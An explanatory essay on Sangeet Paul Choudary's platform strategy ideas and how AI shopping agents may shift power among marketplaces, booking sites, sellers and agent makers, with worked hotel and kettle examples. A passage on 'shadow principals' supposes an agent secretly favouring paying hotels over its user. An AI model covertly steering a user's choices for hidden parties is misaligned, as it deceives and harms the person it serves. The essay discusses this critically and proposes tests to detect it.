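# Sangeet Paul Choudary on AI Agents, Platforms and Disintermediation

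## Who is Sangeet Paul Choudary, and how does he explain the power of platforms?

Sangeet Paul Choudary is a writer and adviser on business strategy. He became known for his work on platforms, which are businesses that let two or more groups, such as buyers and sellers, deal with each other under rules the platform sets. In recent years he has written mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). Marketplaces, search engines and social networks make money as middlemen between people who want something and people who supply it. AI agents are software that can search, compare and buy on a person's behalf. If they take over part of this work, some middlemen may lose their place and others may gain one. Choudary's view of who wins builds on an account of platform power that he helped develop a decade ago.

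That account reached a wide readership in 2016 through *Platform Revolution*, which Choudary wrote with Geoffrey Parker, then a professor of management science at Tulane University, and Marshall Van Alstyne, a professor of information economics at Boston University. Choudary ran Platform Thinking Labs and co-chaired a platform strategy group at MIT, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How Digital Platforms are Revolutionizing Markets* (2016). He writes for executives and argues from business history and analogy far more often than from data, which limits how much readers can rely on some of his claims.

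Choudary publishes his current thinking in his newsletter, *Platforms, AI, and the Economics of BigTech*. He published his book on AI, *Reshuffle*, independently in July 2025. In May 2026 he added an interactive companion website, where readers can explore the book's concepts on a map or follow one of four paths, through jobs, organisations, ecosystems and the wider economy. In *How to reimagine your work in the age of AI*, Choudary (2026) explained that he had first planned another book, but then decided that people who have finished a book mostly need to look up and apply its ideas, and that a linear text is poorly suited to this.

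### How a platform earns money from a match

Parker, Van Alstyne and Choudary define a platform as a business that enables valuable interactions between outside producers and consumers. The platform supplies the infrastructure and sets the conditions for these interactions, but its main purpose is to match producers with consumers. They contrast it with a "pipeline", a firm that buys inputs, processes them in steps and sells the result.

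Amazon's marketplace, where outside merchants sell, is a familiar example. A shopper searches for "kettle", and Amazon ranks the kettles that merchants have listed, shows ratings from earlier buyers and takes the payment. Amazon matches the buyer with a merchant and provides enough trust for two strangers to complete a sale, but it doesn't have to make or own the kettles.

A marketplace of this kind gets better as it grows. Van Alstyne, Parker and Choudary (2016), in *Pipelines, Platforms, and the New Rules of Strategy*, call this a network effect, or a demand-side economy of scale. A steelmaker gains from size because its fixed costs spread over more tonnes, whereas a platform gains because more participants mean better matches and richer data for finding them, which attract more participants. This protects the leader. A marketplace with 1,000 buyers and 100 sellers has 100,000 possible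 pairings, while a rival one-tenth the size on each side has only 1,000, a hundredth as many. Most pairings are worthless, so this comparison exaggerates the gap, but a newcomer still has the problem that buyers will not come without sellers, nor sellers without buyers.

The loop can also run backwards. Van Alstyne and colleagues give the example of the ride-hailing app Lyft. Passengers who open the app and find no cars too often stop using it. Drivers then wait longer between fares, some quit, and cars become even scarcer.

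Once both sides depend on the marketplace, its owner can charge for access. Suppose a merchant sells a kettle for $40, pays the marketplace a 15% commission ($6), and spends an average of $4 per sale on paid placement, which lifts the listing towards the top of the search results. The marketplace's take rate, the share of the transaction's value that it keeps, is $10 out of $40, or 25%. Merchants bid against one another for placement because the first screen has few places. The marketplace can also sell ordinary advertising to brands that want shoppers to notice them, whether or not they buy that day. The commission depends on the sale passing through the marketplace, while the income from placement and advertising depends on a person looking at the page.

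Van Alstyne and colleagues begin their case that platforms beat other firms with mobile phones. In 2007 five manufacturers, including Nokia and Samsung, took 90% of the industry's global profits; by 2015 the iPhone alone took 92%. They credit the App Store, which by January 2015 offered 1.4 million apps and had generated $25 billion for developers. The change was enormous, but one case cannot separate the effect of the App Store from the appeal of the phone, which went on sale a year before the store opened. They support their broader claim, that platforms "virtually always win" when they enter a pipeline firm's market, with well-known successes, but do not count the platforms that failed.

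The same article contains an early warning that platforms, as middlemen, can face competition from their own participants. Zynga built its games on Facebook and then tried to move the players to its own site. Netflix reached its viewers over telecommunications firms' networks but controlled what viewers did with the content, so it could extract value from those firms while still relying on their networks.

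### Thompson's Aggregation Theory

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, built his own account around that relationship with the user and named it Aggregation Theory in 2015. His original article, quoted in tl;dr sec's *Stratechery Aggregation Theory*, divides every consumer market into suppliers, distributors and users. Outsize profits go to a firm that monopolises one of the three parts or integrates two of them. Before the internet, integration depended on controlling distribution. A newspaper that owned the presses and delivery vans, for example, could set terms for both writers and advertisers. When distribution became almost free, supply became abundant, and the advantage passed to firms that controlled demand.

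In Stratechery's *Defining Aggregators*, Thompson sets three conditions for an aggregator. It has a direct relationship with its users. It serves each additional user at no marginal cost, whether for goods, distribution or transactions. And its network grows from the demand side, so new customers become cheaper to win as it gets bigger. Abundant supply makes discovery valuable, so users gather wherever discovery works best. Suppliers follow the users and accept the aggregator's terms. In doing so they commoditise themselves, becoming interchangeable and losing the power to set prices. The additional suppliers then attract more users.

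Aggregators differ in what their supply costs them. Netflix has to buy its programmes. Uber owns no cars but pays to check drivers and vehicles. Google pays nothing for the websites it lists, and their owners spend money to rank higher. Thompson reserves the term "super-aggregator" for Google and Facebook, which attract users and suppliers for free and also let advertisers place ads themselves. Amazon's own retail business fails the cost test for an aggregator because Amazon pays to buy, store and ship every parcel. Its merchant marketplace qualifies at least in part, since Amazon controls the relationship with the shopper and passes the marginal costs to merchants.

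The legal scholar Tim Wu, in a passage that Thompson reprints, calls the theory a mixture of two-sided market theory and a positive feedback loop. That is a fair description of its origins, and it brings the theory close to *Platform Revolution*, though the emphasis differs. Choudary and his co-authors attribute a platform's strength to its network of participants, whereas Thompson thinks an aggregator is strong because users are in the habit of starting there, and they keep doing so because the service is better. On Thompson's version, an aggregator whose users began their search elsewhere would lose its hold on suppliers too. Choudary has since argued that AI undermines the theory's assumptions.

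### The thesis of *Reshuffle*

In *Reshuffle*, Choudary argues that AI's main economic effect is to improve coordination among people, firms and machines. He calls it "a better glue", where others see a smarter brain. He thinks most discussion of AI in business asks the wrong questions by focusing on which tasks AI will automate and which workers it will help. Jeff Towson's *4 GenAI Lessons from Choudary's Book Reshuffle* contrasts this view with *Prediction Machines*, an earlier book which argued that AI makes prediction fast and cheap. If Choudary is right, a firm that uses AI only to speed up its existing steps will miss most of the gain, because competitors will change which steps exist. Manuscrypts' *Reshuffle* (2026), a blogger's review, highlights the same point, that AI changes the structure of whatever system it enters.

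Japanese convenience stores sell millions of bento boxes a day, and in *The 'bento box' guide to the Reshuffle of professional services*, Choudary (2025) traces the structure of the industry back to the dimensions of the box. The compartments fix the portions, so producers need machines that release an exact quantity of rice and cut identical slices. These machines require uniform produce, which leads farmers and seafood suppliers to standardise theirs, and cooks keep the thickness of sauces stable to avoid clogging the equipment. Because the food spoils quickly, refrigerated trucks run fixed loops several times a day and factories work in short bursts matched to expected hourly sales. Choudary concludes that industries form around constraints rather than simply choosing their structure, and that the structure changes when a constraint changes.

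For a constraint that did change, he turns to film editing. Into the early 1990s editors physically cut and taped strips of celluloid. Rearranging a sequence could take days and mistakes were expensive, so decisions came early and experiments were rare. Digital "non-linear" editing made every cut reversible. In Choudary's telling, the effects then spread outwards:

- Directors shot far more footage, because they could sort it out later, and editors could rework a scene dozens of times in one session.
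- Producers could now see and change a cut late in the process, so directors lost their monopoly over it. Junior editors who knew the software overtook veterans who knew celluloid.
- Editing no longer had to happen in one room. Specialist centres grew up in Vancouver for visual effects and in Mumbai and Manila for rotoscoping (tracing figures frame by frame), while software companies such as Avid and Adobe gained influence over the film labs and equipment makers.

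The sequence is plausible, and it distinguishes work getting faster from decisions moving to someone else, which people often confuse. But it oversimplifies the history. Producers were overruling directors long before computers; the studio RKO recut Orson Welles's *The Magnificent Ambersons* against his wishes in 1942. Vancouver's effects industry also owes a good deal to tax credits. Removing the constraint made a new arrangement possible, but law, money and existing contracts helped determine which arrangement emerged and who gained from it.

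Choudary applies the pattern to lawyers, auditors and insurers. He argues that their industries rest on four constraints: people read slowly, evidence sits in documents, reviewers can check only samples at intervals, and data comes in incompatible formats. Regulators wrote fixed procedures around those limits, and firms then built their prices on billable hours and their profits on large numbers of junior staff. In his view, AI removes all four constraints. This is a forecast, and the essay names no law firm or auditor that has reorganised in this way. His argument also suggests a reason for delay, since auditors would still have to follow the existing rules even if software could read every document.

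### Unbundling, coordination and control points

When a constraint disappears, the parts it held together can separate. Choudary calls this unbundling, and he calls recombining the parts in a new way rebundling. He has used the idea for years. In *The Fast Future Arsenal*, he compares it to his daughter's habit of breaking up Lego sets and turning a truck's wheel into an alien's roller skate. His preferred business example is Figma, a design tool that gained an advantage over Adobe. Adobe moved design files to the cloud but kept the file as the unit of work. Figma made the unit smaller, such as a single button, icon or type style, so that teams could share a library of parts and a change to one part appeared everywhere they had used it. A file became just one possible bundle of elements. By the same reasoning, Amazon's marketplace is a bundle of search, ratings, payment, delivery and dispute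 handling, and one company may not always supply them together.

Choudary thinks AI matters most for coordination, because separate parts are of little use unless somebody can make them work together. Earlier forms of coordination needed agreement or force. The shipping container, which Malcom McLean first used commercially in 1956, let cargo move between ships, trains and trucks without being unpacked, but only once ports, shipping lines and manufacturers had accepted the same box. Barcodes spread because Walmart was large enough to insist on them. AI can interpret records that follow no common format, so parties can work from a shared picture without first agreeing on standards. Choudary calls this coordination without consensus. For example, a builder might keep a spreadsheet while the timber merchant sends scanned price lists and the haulier writes emails. A language model can read all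 three and produce one delivery schedule.

The phrase overstates what the mechanism can do, since translating a price list does not settle who pays if the timber arrives late. Choudary partly concedes this in his October 2025 essay *The problem with agentic AI in 2025*. He recalls that railways could not run safely until towns gave up local solar time for standard time zones, and writes that AI agents likewise need rules about their goals, their autonomy and who answers for their mistakes. So common rules are still needed, even if common formats become less necessary. Somebody also has to run the translation, and a company that does so for a whole industry sees everyone's dealings.

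Choudary calls that kind of position a control point, a place in a chain of businesses that others must pass through, which lets its holder set terms. Railways gained such control by owning track, and oil companies by owning pipelines. In September 2025, he argued that digital firms more often gain it by sitting at a boundary where valuable information leaks from one party to another. Stripe, which processes online payments, learns what merchants sell, when and to whom. Facebook learned how people moved around the web through its login button, which spared them from creating new passwords. Amazon learns from every listing and pricing experiment by a merchant, and can apply the lessons across its marketplace and sometimes in its own-brand products. Choudary adds that the information is worth little to a firm that lacks the systems to absorb and use it.

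Some of his examples are stronger than others, because a company can see information without being able to set terms. Most websites that offered Facebook's login also let people sign in with an email address. A merchant who dislikes Stripe's fees can move to another payment processor, though switching takes time and engineering work. Replacing Amazon is much harder for a merchant whose customers start their shopping there.

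## What changes for platforms and advertising when an agent acts for the user?

A shopper who uses an AI agent to search need not start at Amazon or any other particular site, which could weaken Amazon's hold on both shoppers and merchants. Choudary's ideas about constraints and unbundling apply readily to this case, but his own comments on agents are mainly about companies, so much of the argument about shoppers extends his framework.

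### What Choudary has said about agents

In 2024 Choudary distinguished agents from earlier software by describing them as "goal-seeking". In his view, most technology takes over a task, whereas an agent pursues an objective and can work out the tasks itself. The jedi.be blog post *How AI Agents Rewire the Organization* quotes the remark and is about how companies change once parts of them act autonomously.

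Choudary came closer to discussing shopping in September 2025, when he wrote in *Openness is a rug-pull* that browser extensions offering coupons or shopping help often collect large amounts of browsing data and pass it to outside systems (Choudary, 2025). Such an extension sits between the shopper and the shop, as an agent would. He was writing about who gets the data, though, and did not discuss software that picks the product.

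He also touched on bypassing an interface in a podcast interview, The Age Of Intelligence's *Sangeet Choudary*. According to the show's summary, firms lose their hold on customers who can extend a tool or bypass it. He was talking about subscription business software, but the reasoning would also apply to a marketplace's home page.

By November 2025, Choudary was describing agents that analyse events as they happen, then act or pass the decision to the right person, this time in law and audit firms. His emphasis had moved from what one agent can do to the rules under which many agents work together, a change that mostly built on his earlier view.

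### Canals, railways and cheaper clerks

He set out the later view most fully in October 2025, in *The problem with agentic AI in 2025*. He compares rules for agents to the standard time zones that came with the railways. Canals and railways both made freight cheaper, but only railways needed standard time. A common clock let traders price Chicago grain against New York demand on the same schedule, which made a national market possible. Choudary thinks most companies are buying agents just to speed up existing work, without the shared rules that would let them coordinate in new ways.

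Choudary thinks companies use agents as cheaper clerks because of habits left over from robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed clerical steps and that managers judge by the hours it saves. He would rather ask which workflows to eliminate. An insurance claim, for example, usually goes from intake to validation to adjudication because different employees handle each part. Several agents could gather the data, look for anomalies and check the policy at the same time, so these steps would no longer have to happen in sequence.

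He also wants companies to focus less on how fast agents work and more on how to govern them, including when an agent must refer an exception to a person. His example is Toyota, which treated lean manufacturing as a way to coordinate suppliers and let line workers stop production when they found a defect. Western plants copied the visible techniques to cut costs, and their production became more fragile when suppliers faltered.

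The insurer is hypothetical, and the railway history is more complicated than Choudary suggests. American railways ran on dozens of different clocks until they adopted standard time in 1883, about half a century after the first lines opened. Common rules mattered, but the railways were already very useful without them.

### From a firm's workflow to a shopper's

The essay's examples are all organisations, but part of its reasoning carries over easily to shoppers. In the CXOTalk interview *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*, Choudary advises teams to identify the constraint behind a workflow and ask whether it still exists. Someone booking a hotel opens a site, sets filters, reads the first dozen results, skims some reviews and types in a card number. This routine exists largely because people read slowly and get tired, so software that can read every listing doesn't need most of it.

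The advice about governance applies less well to consumer markets. An insurer's managers control the whole claims process and can rewrite it. In a consumer market, the platform controls the page, the shopper instructs the agent, and a third company may have built the agent, so nobody has the authority to set rules for all of them. An insurer is also glad to eliminate its own paperwork because it earns nothing from it, whereas a marketplace earns advertising income from the steps that an agent removes.

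Choudary's own categories also raise doubt about whether shopping agents would reorganise an industry. In the CXOTalk interview he separates the costs of production, transaction and coordination. Lower transaction costs lead people to trade more through markets, while lower coordination costs lead to new forms of organisation, and he thinks AI matters most for coordination. But a shopping agent mainly lowers transaction costs, by making it easier to find a seller, compare offers and pay. Such agents would reorganise an industry only if enough shoppers used them for sellers to rebuild their businesses around them.

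### How a platform loses its audience

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a quiet double room in Lisbon for one night in March, under $220, near the conference centre and with free cancellation. On a booking site, she would have expressed these wishes gradually, through filters and clicks, and the site could have changed them by showing her a rooftop pool. With an agent, she states her goal before any platform can influence it. However, the agent may miss something she would have wanted but did not think to mention.

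The agent then looks in several places, perhaps two booking sites and the hotels' own pages. Some sites provide an application programming interface (API), through which software can request data directly. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that a site without an open API cannot keep agents out, because they can use the ordinary web page and cope when its layout changes. It calls this access "effectively unavoidable", which goes too far, since a site can require a login, block automated visitors or forbid them in its terms of use.

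Platforms have responded differently to agents. Holmes and McLaughlin report in *Why Expedia Won't Fight ChatGPT's Travel Ambitions* that Expedia's chief technology officer, Ramana Thumu, wants to make the company's app as easy as possible for agents to use. Amazon has resisted shopping agents that could threaten its advertising sales. Expedia earns most of its money from bookings, so the difference makes sense if it expects agents to bring it more of them.

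Comparing sites also weakens habit, which Thompson sees as the source of an aggregator's strength. *Agentic Checkout, Human Judgment, And The Marketplace Problem* takes this idea from a Citrini Research scenario presented as a thought exercise, not a prediction. The essay itself reaches the milder conclusion that specialised platforms will survive if they know when to automate and when to use human judgement.

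While an agent acts for the user, nobody is looking at the platform's page. Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss point out in *The Salesforce of agents won't be Salesforce* (Asimov's Addendum) that much of the internet assumes a human visitor. Search engines ranked pages for people, shops arranged their pages to lead people towards a purchase, and analytics software counted people's clicks. Choudary said on the unSILOed Podcast (*Episode 591*, 2025) that we live in an age rich in information and poor in attention. He was explaining the value of storytelling, but advertisers also pay for scarce attention, and an agent's attention is not scarce in the same way.

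The first screen of results matters much less to an agent than to a person, because an agent can read 200 listings almost as easily as ten and re-sort them by the traveller's criteria. The platform's ranking would then matter only if the agent stopped reading early or its model favoured the listings that came first.

Sponsored placement is more exposed, because its purpose is to be seen. Suppose, for illustration, that an advertiser pays $20 for 1,000 page views and 300 of them come from agents. The $20 bought only 700 human views, so the real price is about $28.60 per thousand of them. An advertiser who knew this would pay $14 for the same 1,000 page views, and one who could not tell agents from people might cut spending further to be safe.

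Offers that rely on impulse buying suffer most. According to The Working Agents' *When your user sends an agent instead*, an agent queries rather than scrolls, and a photograph will not make it add a dessert to the order. A booking site would lose the chance to tempt the traveller with a better room or a rental car, along with the commission on them. The traveller might still want a rental car, and a well-designed agent could ask her.

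All this assumes that the agent belongs to the user and can work across several platforms. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* contrasts such a "bring-your-own" agent with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform provides, much as a bowling alley rents out shoes. A platform's agent may never show a competitor's product, and the platform can place offers in the conversation. Amazon Ads already recommends conversations with the Alexa assistant to advertisers because customers say what they want in them. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) warns that platform agents would tighten lock-in and entrench dominant companies.

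### What a hotel booking is worth to each party

How much money shifts depends on how far the agent bypasses the booking site. In this invented example, a hotel room costs $200, and the site charges a 15% commission, or $30. The hotel also pays $0.60 for each click on its sponsored listing. One click in ten leads to a booking, so advertising costs the hotel $6 per booking.

| Route to the booking | Booking site receives | Agent's owner receives | Hotel keeps |
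|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller books on the site | $36 | $0 | $164 |
| Agent books on the site and ignores advertising | $30 | $0 | $170 |
| Agent books direct with the hotel | $0 | $0 | $200 |
| Agent books direct and its owner charges 10% | $0 | $20 | $180 |

If the agent merely ignores advertising, the site loses a sixth of its revenue from the booking. Its profit could fall by a much larger share, because showing an advertisement costs the site almost nothing. If the site spends $24 per booking on staff, payments and its own marketing, its profit falls from $12 to $6. A platform can therefore have good reason to resist agents even when they bring it sales.

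The hotel's gain is less certain than it appears in the table, because some guests found the hotel only through the advertisement. A hundred bookings at $164 bring in $16,400. At $170 each, the hotel needs 97 bookings to match that, ignoring the cost of servicing the rooms, so it is worse off if agents send more than three of the hundred guests to a cheaper hotel. Hotels as a group are in a better position, because much of their advertising only moves guests from one hotel to another.

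With direct bookings, the hotel would have to pay out of its $200 for the card processing, fraud checks and late-night cancellation support that the commission used to cover. It may also have to share the saving. At a direct price of $190, the traveller would save $10 and the hotel would receive $190. The agent's owner could raise its fee from 10% to almost 15% before the hotel would prefer an agent that booked through the site.

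### What the platform still has

In the CXOTalk interview, Choudary asks whether a new technology reinforces or dismantles the logic of the incumbents' business. In the booking site's case, agents undermine its advertising but don't affect its commission as long as they keep booking there.

Amazon's logistics give it more protection. In *The 'data moats' fallacy* (September 2025), Choudary explains how Netflix beat the rental chain Blockbuster when both rented out DVDs. Netflix customers queued the films they wanted next, so the company could forecast demand across the country and serve it from national stock. Blockbuster copied the postal service and dropped its late fees, but still depended on what each local shop had on its shelves. Choudary thinks Amazon has a similar advantage because it places stock according to expected demand and promises delivery dates it has calculated it can meet.

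He does not apply this to shopping agents, but it extends to them easily. An agent told to buy a kettle by Thursday would have good reason to choose Amazon, even if nobody saw the home page. The trade podcast Let's talk Marketplace makes the same distinction in *Amazon's "Apple Move"* (2026), arguing that agents mainly threaten discovery, ranking and retail media (the advertising space that retailers sell), not logistics.

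A booking site has no warehouses, but it does have guest reviews that an agent would want to read. It collects those reviews from people who book through the site. If agents read them and then booked directly, the site would gather fewer new reviews and become less useful to other agents. Lyft faces the same backward loop when passengers and drivers leave.

### Advertising aimed at the agent

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, address the consumer markets that Choudary's October essay leaves out. They expect agents to break the link between human attention and online content, a link that pays for much of the web. Network effects that depend on people visiting a site themselves may weaken, and click counts lose their value once bots produce the clicks. Their essay is theoretical and offers no measurements, and they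 say that the effects will differ between markets and that nobody can forecast them reliably. Mobile Dev Memo's *The Prosperous Society, Part 2* is more sceptical and dismisses independent shopping agents as a "mirage". If that is right, most shoppers will keep looking at the platform's page or use the platform's agent, and the booking site will keep most of its $36.

Stocker and Lehr think advertising will survive when people stop looking. Companies may move their budgets from websites to AI developers and try to influence what the agents recommend. Stocker and Lehr explain the danger as a principal–agent problem, which arises when one party (the principal) delegates work to another whose interests differ and whose actions are hard to observe. The developer, a platform or an advertiser may also have shaped the AI agent's behaviour, even though the traveller appears to be its principal. Stocker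 and Lehr call these hidden parties "shadow principals".

In the hotel example, suppose the agent's owner charges its 10% and also accepts $6 from the hotel to favour it. The hotel now keeps $174, still $10 more than when the traveller booked on the site, but it is again paying for advertising, this time to the agent's owner. This advertising is also harder for the traveller to see. A booking site can label a listing as sponsored, and she can scroll past it to the others. If the agent shows her only one hotel, or three, she can't know which ones it left out or why.

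Stocker and Lehr add that the risk falls unevenly, because people with technical skill and money can customise an agent, while most will use it as supplied. They also note that the better an agent serves its user, the more she trusts it, and the more harm it can do if it stops serving her.

Choudary's advice on governance is hardest to apply to shoppers here. A company can set goals for its own agents, decide when they must escalate a decision and inspect the results. The traveller can tell her agent to ask before it spends more than $200, but she cannot audit its shortlist. Stocker and Lehr think greater transparency would solve only part of the problem, and want measurement systems that can detect when an agent is serving someone else. For instance, an outside tester could send an agent the same request thousands of times, changing only which hotels pay the agent's owner, and count how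 often the recommendation changes.

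## Who gains bargaining power when agents choose?

A hotel that stops paying a booking site for advertising may soon be paying an agent's owner instead. How much it pays depends on which of the two can more easily replace the other. Choudary addressed the general question of who holds such bargaining power in a January 2026 newsletter essay about AI competition between the United States and China. The essay is about industry rather than shopping, but it contains his case against Thompson's Aggregation Theory.

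### Why Choudary thinks aggregation is losing its force

Choudary starts with four things an economy needs to profit from AI. Energy supplies the capacity to do work, intelligence determines what work to do, execution carries out individual tasks, and coordination fits tasks together across places and companies. None can replace another, so he concludes that power goes to whoever controls the scarcest.

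Choudary argues that intelligence was the scarce resource from the mid-1990s. Computing, bandwidth and distribution became cheap, while good algorithms and product design stayed rare. A company that had them could win users' attention and buy whatever else it needed. He thinks AI reverses this, because a capable model that anyone can obtain earns its owner little. The scarce ability then becomes making factories, vehicles, power grids and supply chains work together reliably. He sees the real AI bubble as the belief that intelligence can keep earning unusually high profits.

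Choudary finds a precedent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and parts of Europe led in invention while American firms invested in standard parts, large factories and railways. American firms easily adopted European engineering techniques, but the American system of production did not spread to Europe in return. He compares the United States today to Britain in 1880, and China to the United States in 1900. The comparison leaves out the advantages American industry had besides better coordination, including cheap coal and ore and a huge home market behind high tariffs.

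His criticism of Aggregation Theory is also weaker for consumer markets than for heavy industry. Thompson's three conditions for an aggregator concern its users and the cost of winning and serving them, not scarce intelligence. If good search became available everywhere, people would have less reason to start at Google or Amazon, but they might still get into the habit of starting with one assistant. Its maker would then hold the position Thompson describes.

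### Making your neighbour's product cheap

Choudary uses the term strategic commoditisation for making one layer of an industry cheap so that profit moves to a neighbouring layer that you control. His example is China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If every robot maker can get a good model for free, the profit on a robot goes to whoever supplies the motors, batteries and integration, all areas where Chinese firms are strong. Companies such as the carmaker BYD and the drone maker DJI reuse components and experience across products, so progress in one lowers the cost of others.

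Choudary insists that openness is a deliberate strategy and not a response to restricted access to chips. He infers this mainly from who would benefit, but a laboratory might also publish its model to attract developers who would otherwise ignore it. The effect on prices would be the same either way. Software companies have long used a similar tactic, known as "commoditising the complement". Google, for instance, gave Android to phone makers and earned its money from searches made on those phones.

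Applying the idea to shopping extends Choudary's argument. Suppose a shopper pays $40 for a kettle that costs $25 to make and deliver, leaving $15 for the merchant, the marketplace and the agent's maker to divide. If ten agents are equally good, no agent maker can claim much of the $15. But the maker of the one popular agent can make ten equally good marketplaces compete for its shoppers. So Amazon would like agents to be cheap and interchangeable, and an agent maker would like the same of shops, which gives each a reason to give away or standardise what the other sells.

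### Can a marketplace keep its power without the screen?

Choudary's evidence comes from factories and supply chains, so it applies best to marketplaces that move goods. In *The 'data moats' fallacy*, he argues that data alone doesn't protect a platform. Rivals can often find substitute data and can copy features built on data, and each additional record usually adds less value than the last. A company is safer when it has built its whole operation around the data, because a rival would have to dismantle its own business to imitate it.

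One such operation is risk pooling, holding stock centrally instead of guessing what each place will want. Suppose each of 100 towns buys ten kettles a week on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. To cover a rise of two standard deviations, a shop in each town needs about six spares, or roughly 630 in total. If demand varies independently between towns, the highs and lows largely cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only about 32 and a national warehouse needs about 63 spares. The marketplace keeps this saving whether a person or an agent places the orders.

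Delivery density is more vulnerable to agents. Choudary argues that the cost of local delivery depends on how many orders arrive per square kilometre per hour, more than on a company's total volume. If a van and driver cost $30 an hour, each parcel costs $6 to deliver at five stops an hour, but $2 at fifteen. Agents that split a household's shopping among the cheapest sellers would spread each seller's deliveries further apart, unless the sellers shared a carrier.

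Amazon is offering to be that carrier. In May 2026 it opened its freight, warehouses and parcel delivery to any company, with Procter & Gamble and 3M among the first named customers, according to *The Third Time Amazon Did This*. Shares in FedEx and UPS fell on the news, as Stratechery's *Amazon's Durability* noted. Choudary (2020), in *Amazon is a logistics beast*, had already described how Amazon adds warehouses and vehicles, then rents them out as a service. Selling logistics protects the company better than it protects its marketplace, because a merchant could find buyers through an agent, ship through Amazon and pay no marketplace commission.

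Agents could also take away some of the information about future demand that these systems depend on. Amazon learns what people may buy later when they search, compare products and put off a purchase, much as Netflix did from its DVD queue. If people do this through an agent, Amazon sees only the final order, while the agent's maker knows, for example, that 40,000 people plan to buy a kettle this month. The maker has no warehouse to stock, but it could trade that information for better terms.

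Booking sites have less to bargain with. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) accept that travel intermediaries can vouch for suggestions, offer insurance and settle disputes, but they expect agents to make switching so easy that fierce competition cuts the intermediaries' profits. Handling late-night cancellations well is useful coordination, but a site has little power to set terms if an agent can switch to two others that do it equally well. Taking payments also gives a site little power, because a hotel can hire a processor to do it.

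Choudary's reasoning suggests that a marketplace has much more bargaining power if it has a delivery network that would take a rival many years and billions of dollars to copy than if it mainly connects buyers and sellers and ranks them.

### Sellers and shoppers

Agents free sellers from depending on one site's ranking but also expose them to much closer comparison. Twenty merchants offering the same kettle would compete on little besides price and delivery, and their margins would shrink. A small hotel with unusually quiet rooms could do better, because an agent would find it even on the fourth page of results. According to Choudary, the suppliers with the most to gain are those who can do something others cannot easily copy.

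In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists at MIT, Harvard and Boston University, reach a more mixed conclusion. They expect agents to steer buyers towards better products, which would encourage firms to make what people want rather than what marketing can persuade them to buy. But matching buyers closely to products can also raise prices. A traveller who badly wants quiet may pay more once her agent has found the one hotel that offers it. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making search easier, and that this largely did not happen. Sellers may also hide fees or complicate their prices to confuse agents.

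Shoppers gain most from agents where firms now profit from shoppers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use the phone. Agents may also help shoppers bargain better. Shahidi and colleagues point out that standard bargaining models assume people are impatient, while an agent can start months early and negotiate with many sellers at once.

Ariel Rubinstein's model, in which two sides take turns making offers, shows how much patience can be worth. Suppose there is a $60 gap between the least a hotel would accept and the most a traveller would pay. Each round of delay reduces the value of the traveller's share by a fifth and the hotel's by a twentieth, and the hotel makes the first offer. In the model's solution, the hotel's share is (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.95), or five-sixths, so it gets $50 and she gets $10. If an agent makes her as patient as the hotel,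 her share rises to about $29.

Most hotels post a price and don't haggle, and those that do haggle could use their own agents. An agent that knows a guest would pay $220 can hurt her by revealing the figure. Shahidi and colleagues therefore distinguish a market's efficiency from the division of its gains. Agents could make trade more efficient and still leave most of the benefit with sellers or the agents' makers. Choudary's essay explains which companies profit when intelligence becomes cheap, but users hold no control point in it and gain only as far as competition forces those companies to pass on their savings.

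### When an agent maker becomes the next gatekeeper

Agent makers seem to have little bargaining power under the January argument. If capable models are abundant, so are agents built on them, and a maker that charges hotels 10% should lose business to one that charges 5%. Shahidi and colleagues partly agree. Good human brokers are scarce, but a maker can copy an agent at negligible cost, which should weaken the agent's pricing power. But if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price might rise with the value of the deal.

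Besides supplying intelligence, an agent maker stores the user's preferences and payment details and gets companies with incompatible systems to work together. *AI's Big Payoff Is Coordination, Not Automation* (Choudary, 2026) attributes AI's main benefit to lower "translation" costs between teams, tools and data. An agent that arranges a flight, a hotel and a taxi through three companies does the same kind of translating for a traveller. By this reasoning, its maker could gain power as a coordinator even if its model were no better than anyone else's. Choudary's framework can therefore support opposite forecasts about agent makers' power, depending on whether one sees them as selling intelligence or coordination.

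Bargaining power depends on how users behave. An agent maker becomes a gatekeeper, even if it has rivals, when people let it choose for them and stay with it, and sellers have no other way to reach them. Suppose five agents each serve a fifth of all travellers, and every traveller uses only one. A hotel that refuses one agent loses a fifth of the market, however good the terms from the other four. In this situation, which economists call a competitive bottleneck, each maker can charge hotels for access to its users while competing for those users with a free service. If travellers routinely ask two agents, the hotel can refuse the one that charges it more and still reach them.

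An assistant's memory makes people less likely to use a second assistant. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* warns that an assistant with years of knowledge about someone will serve them far better than a new one, so leaving it will be harder than leaving a shopping site. This source of power is separate from the model's capability, and cheaper models don't remove it.

The cost of running agents adds to the pressure on sellers. Answering one more search cost Google almost nothing, but each task an agent performs uses a noticeable amount of computing that somebody has to pay for. Shahidi and colleagues think makers may charge subscriptions, offer agents free with advertising, or bundle them with phones or delivery. Makers that don't charge users have a strong reason to charge sellers such as hotels instead.

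The same paper casts doubt on Choudary's premise that models will stop being a source of power. It is unclear whether the best agents will come from companies that build their own models. If they do, the agent business will probably be as concentrated as the model business already is. Choudary's premise may hold better for shopping than for scientific research, since an agent can compare 200 hotels using a model that is good enough but not the best.

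### Who decides which agents get in?

A platform can also defend itself by supplying the agent or by keeping other agents out. Shahidi and colleagues classify agents by whether the user or the platform provides them, and by whether they are generalists or specialists. A user's own generalist can carry her preferences from travel to groceries. Her own travel specialist has less information about groceries but books trips better, and it can still compare competing sites. Neither gets the private data and close integration that a platform can give its own agent, and the platform may slow or degrade their access.

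A platform faces a difficult choice between offering its own agent and accepting agents that users bring. Its own agent lets it steer shoppers and observe what they do, but it has to pay for the computing, and shoppers who distrust the agent may stay away. Accepting users' agents spares it the computing bill and some legal liability, but it loses insight into its customers, much of its ability to steer them, and some of its hold over them. For a platform that earns its money from steering, these losses outweigh the savings.

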